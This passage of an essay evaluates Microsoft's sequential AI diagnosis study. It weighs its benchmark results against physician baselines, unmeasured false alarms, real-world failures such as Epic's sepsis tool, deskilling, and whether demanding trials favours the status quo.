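- They set a date for reviewing the decision, whether it was to permit the technology or restrict it.

The requirements won't settle disagreements about values, such as how much extra wealth is worth a small risk of extinction. Meeting them also costs money, so applying them in full to every new app would be silly. They are most useful for assessing large claims.

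### Microsoft's diagnosis study

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of an AI system that diagnoses patients. Microsoft titled its announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence*. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult textbooks and online references. On more typical cases from emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

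Most medical AI systems receive all the information about a patient at once. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes a tool that instead decides what to ask, orders tests and revises its ideas as the results come in. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version in detail. One AI model plays five members of a medical panel. One member ranks the most likely diseases, another chooses tests, and a third argues against the leading theory. The other two watch the cost and check the panel's work. A separate model holds the patient's file and reveals a finding only when asked, and another compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

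The study is good evidence that AI can investigate a difficult written case better than a general physician working alone. The system probably did not succeed by remembering the answers, because an early version did about as well on the 56 newest cases as on the older ones. Nori and colleagues had kept those 56 cases hidden from the developers, and most had appeared after the models' training data ended. The system could also reach about 80% accuracy with tests that, by the researchers' estimates, cost less than those the physicians ordered.

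The size of the AI's advantage depends heavily on the comparison. In the 2025 version, 21 general physicians who were not allowed to look anything up scored 20%, so the researchers could describe the AI as four times as accurate. In the 2026 results, physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with them, which reduces the advantage to about 2.3 times. On the emergency cases it is about 1.7 times.

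A general physician would normally refer many of these patients to a specialist, but neither version of the study included specialists or teams of doctors, who could make a large difference. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) reports a study in which AI did better than less experienced clinicians but not as well as experts. A hospital considering buying the system should also compare it with an ordinary AI model. In the 2025 tests, OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% without Microsoft's panel, and the panel mainly made the tests cheaper.

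There is much less evidence about harm than about benefit. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false alarms, because none of the journal's cases involved a healthy patient. False alarms were also the problem with lie detectors. Suppose ten of 1,000 patients have a rare, serious disease. At the study's rates, the AI would find about eight of them and a physician about four. But if the AI also wrongly suspected the disease in 5% of the other patients, and a physician did so in 1%, the AI would send about 40 more people for unnecessary scans or biopsies. These false alarm rates are invented, but a hospital would need to know the real ones.

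A good result in a company's own tests can also disappear in practice. The software company Epic sold American hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* says the tool looked accurate in Epic's own checks but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on more than 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan and found that it also raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

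Even a correct diagnosis helps only if it changes what happens to the patient. A 2025 study of nearly 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi found that staff who used an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, but it found no clear difference in whether patients felt better. Many of the patients had minor illnesses that would have cleared up anyway. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes a trial in which certified diagnostic software saved doctors time without making them more accurate. This could still be a benefit if they spent the time on other patients. In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), David Reich, a senior doctor at a New York hospital group, said of another successful AI study that the open question was how to introduce the technology in ways that improve care.

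The final diagnosis is only part of a doctor's job. Early on, a doctor has to keep a list of what might be wrong to avoid overlooking something dangerous. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that models were good at naming the final illness but worse at producing this list. Microsoft's system keeps such a list, but a score for its final answer doesn't measure how good the list was during the diagnosis.

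An assessor would also want the results for different groups of patients. A system that was right for 90% of men and 76% of women would average 83% with equal numbers of each. Nori and colleagues suggest that people in remote or poor areas could gain the most, which is plausible because many of them can't see a specialist at all. But the cases came from a leading American journal, and a clinic without a scanner can't follow advice to order a scan.

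Some of the possible harms would be easier to reverse than others. A hospital could switch off a system that gave bad advice, but it could not undo an unnecessary operation. A loss of skill is somewhere in between. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish doctors who had become used to AI that highlights growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of colonoscopies, compared with 28.4% before the AI was introduced. The study could not rule out other causes, but if the doctors had lost some skill, switching off the AI would not immediately restore it.

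Microsoft's researchers designed the system, the test and the marking scheme. To check the test, physicians reviewed 508 answers from the model that held the patient files and found none that revealed the diagnosis. The company also plans a study with a Boston hospital, though EconoTimes reports no start date. Real patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. This would answer many of the doubts about simulation, but an independent group should run at least one such trial and follow the patients to see whether they recover.

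The hospital would need to review its decision regularly, because Microsoft's panel can run on many AI models. If the company switched to a newer model, the old results might no longer apply, even if the product kept its name. A sensible rule would require a new test after every major change as well as on a fixed date.

### Do these demands favour the status quo?

A supporter of the technology could object that ordinary medicine has never had to meet all these requirements. David Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated in 2023 that misdiagnosis kills or permanently disables about 795,000 Americans a year. If AI could prevent even a tenth of these cases, delaying it a year for extra trials would leave nearly 80,000 people dead or disabled who might have been saved. No one could tell which patients the AI would have helped, so these victims would go unnoticed.

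Kapoor and colleagues share some of this concern. They accept that slowing change can give people valuable time, but they criticise those who treat preserving existing arrangements as a goal in itself. They cite resistance to self-driving cars despite evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers. They also discuss the claim that AI will quickly cure most diseases. Sceptics answer that clinical trials take years, and often stop there. Kapoor and colleagues think sceptics should then ask how to make the trials faster.

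The British RECOVERY trial shows how much faster trials can be. In 2020 it tested several treatments for COVID-19 in ordinary hospitals, using simple forms and assigning patients at random. Within about three months it had found that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third, and that hydroxychloroquine, which many doctors were already prescribing, did not help. These findings saved lives both by speeding up the use of dexamethasone and by stopping the use of hydroxychloroquine.

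AI tools could go through similar trials without much delay. A health service that can't install a tool in every clinic at once could draw lots to decide which clinics get it first, then compare their patients with patients at clinics still waiting for it. Doctors could first use the tool as a second opinion, so most mistakes would be easy to catch. The requirement to state a comparison would also apply to a hospital that rejects the tool, which would have to report its own rate of misdiagnosis.

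The objection is right about irreversible harms. If a mistake could be permanent and very large, the requirements do favour waiting, and they should. Hospitals or professional bodies could also keep demanding more evidence to protect their business. A fixed date for a decision would limit this, especially if the rules set out what would happen if the evidence was still unclear by then.

Asking for more evidence does not always preserve the status quo. After the American government's committee called for further research on leaded petrol in January 1926, the companies went back to selling it, and it soon became the established product. Something similar is happening with medical AI. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. If governments put off assessing medical AI, these people will go on using a product that nobody has properly compared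 with the alternatives.
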